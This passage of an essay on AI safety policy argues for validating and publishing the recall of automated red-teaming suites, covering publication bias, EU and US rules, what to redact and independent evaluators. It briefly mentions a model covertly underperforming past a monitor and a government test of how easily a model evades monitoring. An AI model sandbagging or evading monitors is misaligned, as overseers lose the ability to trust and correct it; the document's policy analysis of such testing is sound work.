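There is some evidence that developers are not generally reluctant to publish bad news. After giving its figures on the monitor, OpenAI admits that the monitor probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. Anthropic reports that in one set of tests, without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security tasks at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated. But a poor recall figure may be harder to admit, because it would cast doubt on the evidence behind decisions a developer has already made,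 whereas a developer can promise to improve the next version of a model or monitor.

A developer gains little from publishing a favourable number if it expects critics to distrust the result. If it built the suite, chose the matching rule and scored the replies with its own model, critics would question whether it had assessed itself fairly. Anthropic has warned that model judges may favour models from the same company, according to Business Standard. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a similar complaint about a different set of claims, Anthropic's security results. She objected that Anthropic gave no comparison to existing automated tools and no false-positive rates, and that the lack of a public release kept experts from checking the results.

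If developers did publish only their good results, the published figures would be misleading. Suppose many developers have suites with a true recall of 70% for severe harms, each tests its suite on 20 independent findings, and only those whose suites recover at least 16 publish. About 24% of them would reach that level by luck. Their published results would average about 83%, and readers would not see the others. Developers can remedy this by announcing the comparison before running it, so that a missing result is noticeable. Anthropic did something close to this when it set its goal for Anvil months in advance.

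### What the law requires

A law could force developers to publish comparisons they would rather not publish, but the main rules adopted in 2025 do not require them to.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring such comparisons. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to the version published in July 2025 commit to rigorously evaluating models that pose systemic risks, with attention to internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is sound within the test itself, and externally valid if it also reflects how the model behaves outside the test.

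A suite that misses most of what skilled people find has doubtful external validity, so a developer could use a comparison with a campaign as evidence that its suite is valid. But the code doesn't require that comparison, and a signatory might instead argue that its test environments are realistic. The detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far they involved outside evaluators. The act doesn't require developers to prove that their tests detect what they are supposed to detect, and it allows them to redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public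 safety.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Repeatable tests are useful, but they are not necessarily valid. The invented suite could miss the same nine severe findings on every run and still pass a repeatability check. The governor later agreed to amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Regulators and courts have yet to interpret the wording that determines whether New York's final text, or Illinois's rules for frontier developers, requires more than California's law.

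Regulators can still ask for recall. An official who reads that a developer relied on automated testing could reasonably ask for evidence that the testing works, and the EU's code provides the strongest basis for that request.

### The case for withholding detail

Even summary figures can help an attacker, which gives a developer a better argument for secrecy than the danger of publishing prompts, since hardly anyone would ask for those. If a developer reports that its suite recovers 90% of findings on chat and 10% on long agent tasks, attackers learn where its testing is weakest. A list of the strategies that the suite missed would help them even more. The developer may also be unable to fix some weaknesses quickly, and other companies' models may share them.

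This is a serious reason to leave out the names of strategies and to delay publication until repairs are finished, but a much weaker reason to publish nothing, because developers already release similarly sensitive figures. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports how often each of its models, tested without the production safeguards, refused adversarial prompts for each type of harm. On the most severe biology prompts, Astra refused 98.2% and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna refused 73.0%. An attacker learns from this which model is easier to break and in which field. OpenAI evidently decided that the public benefit outweighed that risk. A test suite's recall helps an attacker less directly, since it is calculated from failures that a campaign found and that the developer already knows about.

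Most of a validation report contains no attack at all:

| Can be published | Should stay private |
|---|---|
| Number of findings by severity and broad type of harm | Prompts and conversations |
| The matching rule and how often reviewers agreed | Worked examples that reveal a technique |
| Recall and precision, as counts with intervals | Names of strategies that still work |
| The grid of suite and expert severity ratings | The harmful replies |
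| Testers' number, experience, hours and access | Details of filters and their thresholds |

An attacker would learn almost nothing from the sentence "the suite recovered 11 of 20 high-severity findings and rated six of them high", but a reader would learn that the suite shouldn't replace people in testing for severe harms. The one-page reporting template for the invented campaign could be published almost unchanged.

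If the table showed a single missed finding under a narrow heading, an attacker might guess what it was. The developer could merge that heading with a broader one and say so. It should not change the overall count of severe misses, because readers need that number most.

Readers would still have to trust the counts. A developer can make them harder to alter by publishing a cryptographic hash of the locked reference list before the suite runs. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. An auditor with access to the list could later confirm that the developer hadn't removed inconvenient findings after seeing the suite's results. The hash reveals nothing useful about the findings, provided the file contains random text to prevent guessing. It can't show that the original list was complete or fair.

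### Outside evaluators as holders of the list

An independent evaluator could solve several of these problems by running the campaign and keeping the reference list. The developer's suite builders wouldn't see the findings, the evaluator's staff would do the matching, and the evaluator would publish the counts regardless of the result. Developers already share sensitive material this way. OpenAI doesn't publish its three biological threat scenarios but gave them to selected third parties for feedback and validation.

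The evaluator would have to report severe failures to the developer's safeguards team immediately, not after the comparison is over, so that the team could repair the live product. The comparison can still go ahead if the developer has already frozen the suite and kept a copy of the original model. The suite's maintainers would see the findings only after the suite had run.

Choosing the evaluator is harder. The four organisations that tested Astra have longstanding relationships with OpenAI and know its policies and safeguards well, which makes them better attackers, but they may also hope for more contracts. A government body such as AISI doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but it still needs the developer to give it access and time. When AISI examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring, it couldn't complete its tests of the model as an agent, and it reported that limited time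 had reduced the depth of its analysis. A full campaign with matching would need much longer.

Gray Swan has some of the right arrangements for validating suites. In December 2026 it launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA. It says it funds its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control, follows a published conflict-of-interest policy, and lets others examine and reuse the results. It also has a large pool of human testers. But it works privately for the companies it would be judging, and it has its own automated red-teaming technology, so it might have to assess a competitor's product or its own.

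Splitting the work would reduce these conflicts. One organisation could run the campaign, a second could match and rate the findings, and a public body could keep the locked list and decide when to release the totals. The developer could pay into a common fund instead of hiring the evaluator directly, so that no one would lose a customer over a harsh result.

A shared list would also make suites comparable for the first time. Several developers could run their suites against one frozen model that the evaluator had already red-teamed, and the evaluator could score them all by the same matching rule. The results would apply most directly to that model, and each developer would still need to check its suite on its own model. But if a suite missed half of the severe findings in this test, its developer would struggle to argue that it could replace human testers elsewhere.
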